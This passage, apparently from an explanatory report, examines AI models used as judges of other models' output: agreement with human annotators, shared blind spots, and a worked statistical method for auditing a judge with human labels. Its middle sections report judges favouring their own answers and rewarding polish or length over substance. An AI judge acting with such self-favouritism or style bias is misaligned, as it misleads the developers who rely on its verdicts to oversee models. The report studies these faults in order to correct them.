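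Companies also use routing in production. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes an online retailer's system that answers easy items directly, sends harder ones to a model that reasons at length, and sends items to people when both methods look unreliable. The human labels then become test data for the next version. As in screening, people should also label a few random items to catch the judge's confident mistakes.

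### How closely judges match people

On well-defined questions, AI judges now agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked whether responses broke a specific rule. The judge agreed with annotators 86.7% of the time (a kappa of 0.71), and annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (0.76). *Chain of Risk* (2026) scored the safety of models' reasoning from 1 to 5. Judges and people gave exactly the same score to 84.7% of samples, and pairs of people did so for 80.9%. The two checks covered only 90 and 80 items, respectively.

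An AI judge and a person can have similar agreement scores but make different mistakes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified what models do with a claim after a user disputes it. On the hardest question, which had four possible answers, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert and 0.54 between two people. The paper takes this as a sign that the question itself is hard. But on items where the two people agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. On a simpler version of the question, whether the model kept or dropped its claim, the judge matched them 85.2% of the time. A judge may therefore be reliable on a simple version of a question but not on a detailed one.

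The same danger exists in specialist work. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had people and AI judges score models' step-by-step analyses of human rights cases. In two of the settings, the AI judges found the third step the least complete, while the people found deeper problems in the fourth. A developer who relied on the AI judges might have fixed the wrong step. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested models on decisions that European executives face, concluded that expert evaluation remained the best method. The one AI judge it tested reproduced biases that earlier research had described.

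Language models can match human labels more often when people guide them. When Liu and colleagues relabelled part of their gold set for Skywork, unaided language models matched the original labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and similar labelled examples, they matched 93% and 84%. People working without AI tools matched 81% and 76%. This comparison somewhat favours the guided models, because the people who made the original labels had also used AI tools.

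### Faults that the judge shares with the model

An AI judge is more likely to miss an error that it couldn't fix without help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* found that judges often overlook corrections prompted by users, and tested this with planted errors. A model judged pairs of responses in which only one had fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, but 72.2% when it needed a user's feedback. If a developer uses the same model to write and to judge, the judge will be least reliable on the errors that the writer can't fix alone.

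Good presentation can also mislead automatic scoring. Liu and colleagues report results from RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model chooses the response that is better in substance. A leading model did so 80% of the time when both responses had the same style, but 54% of the time when the worse one was better presented. Their own best model, trained on the 26 million curated pairs, fell only from 95% to 86.5%, so better data can reduce this bias considerably.

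In Lee and colleagues' experiment, AI labels apparently rewarded length about as much as human labels did, so replacing one with the other wouldn't remove the bias. The average summary grew from 132 characters to 164 after training on AI labels and to 161 after training on human ones. Correcting for length lowered both models' win rates by 12 points.

A high benchmark score doesn't show that a model can judge specialist work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026, Hong reported that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index, met that standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The models were doing the work, not judging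 it, but a model that can't meet a standard may also have trouble recognising work that does.

AI judges can also favour their own output. A developer who lets a model choose between its own answers and a specialist's could therefore discard the better examples. Using another company's model as the judge avoids the most direct kind of favouritism, but several models can still miss the same errors, and a vote among them won't reveal those errors.

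### Auditing the judge

A developer can correct for a judge's errors without knowing their cause, by having people label a random sample of the same responses. Suppose a judge marks 4.0% of 100,000 responses as violations. People then label a random 1,000 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and find 25 violations that the judge missed (2.5%) and 10 safe responses that it wrongly flagged (1.0%).

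corrected rate = judge's rate + missed − wrongly flagged = 4.0% + 2.5% − 1.0% = 5.5%

Only 3.0 of the 4.0 points in the judge's figure are real violations, and the judge catches just 55% of all real violations. The figure looks only moderately wrong because the false flags partly cancel out the missed violations.

The 95% margin of error depends on how often the judge and the people disagree:

margin = 1.96 × √[(m + f − (m − f)²) / n]

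Here m is the share missed, f is the share wrongly flagged and n is the number of human labels. With m at 0.025, f at 0.010 and n at 1,000, the margin is about 1.2 points. Without the judge, the same 1,000 labels would give 5.5% plus or minus 1.4 points. Having the judge assess another million responses would barely narrow the margin, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 that people labelled.

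The judge replaces about 500 extra human labels, which would cost about $210 at a minute each and $25 an hour. Running the judge once on each of the 100,000 responses would cost about $900 at the prices above, even with very short verdicts. If the developer only wants to know the violation rate, buying more labels is cheaper than using the judge. But if each label takes a specialist ten minutes at $100 an hour, 500 labels cost about $8,300, and the judge is much cheaper.

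An AI judge saves more human labelling if it makes fewer errors or if the developer chooses the sample better. Suppose the judge also scores each response, and the 6% of responses that score just below the flagging threshold contain four-fifths of the violations it misses. The developer could have people label about 150 flagged responses, 250 borderline ones and 600 of the rest, then estimate the overall violation rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of all responses.

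| Use of 1,000 human labels | Margin | Labels needed for that margin without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | ±1.4 points | 1,000 |
| The judge above, random sample | ±1.2 points | 1,500 |
| The same judge, more labels on flagged and borderline responses | ±0.7 points | 4,100 |
| A better judge (misses 0.5%, wrongly flags 0.2%), random sample | ±0.5 points | 7,400 |

The last two margins are rough because they depend on a few errors in the sample. Lail cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

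An audit also goes out of date. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's catch rate and false-flag rate in the estimate, so a developer can reuse those rates if they stay the same. Suppose the judge flags 6.0% of responses the next month. If it still catches 55% of violations and wrongly flags about 1.1% of safe responses, the true violation rate is about 9.2%. Adding the earlier correction of 1.5 points would give 7.5%. Neither figure is reliable if users have started asking about new subjects, so the developer should label a fresh sample whenever the model, the judge or the traffic changes.

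The correction treats the human labels as the truth, so if reviewers and the judge both pass a fluent answer with a dangerous drug dose, the audit counts it as safe. In this procedure, only a specialist rechecking some of the responses that both passed could find the error.
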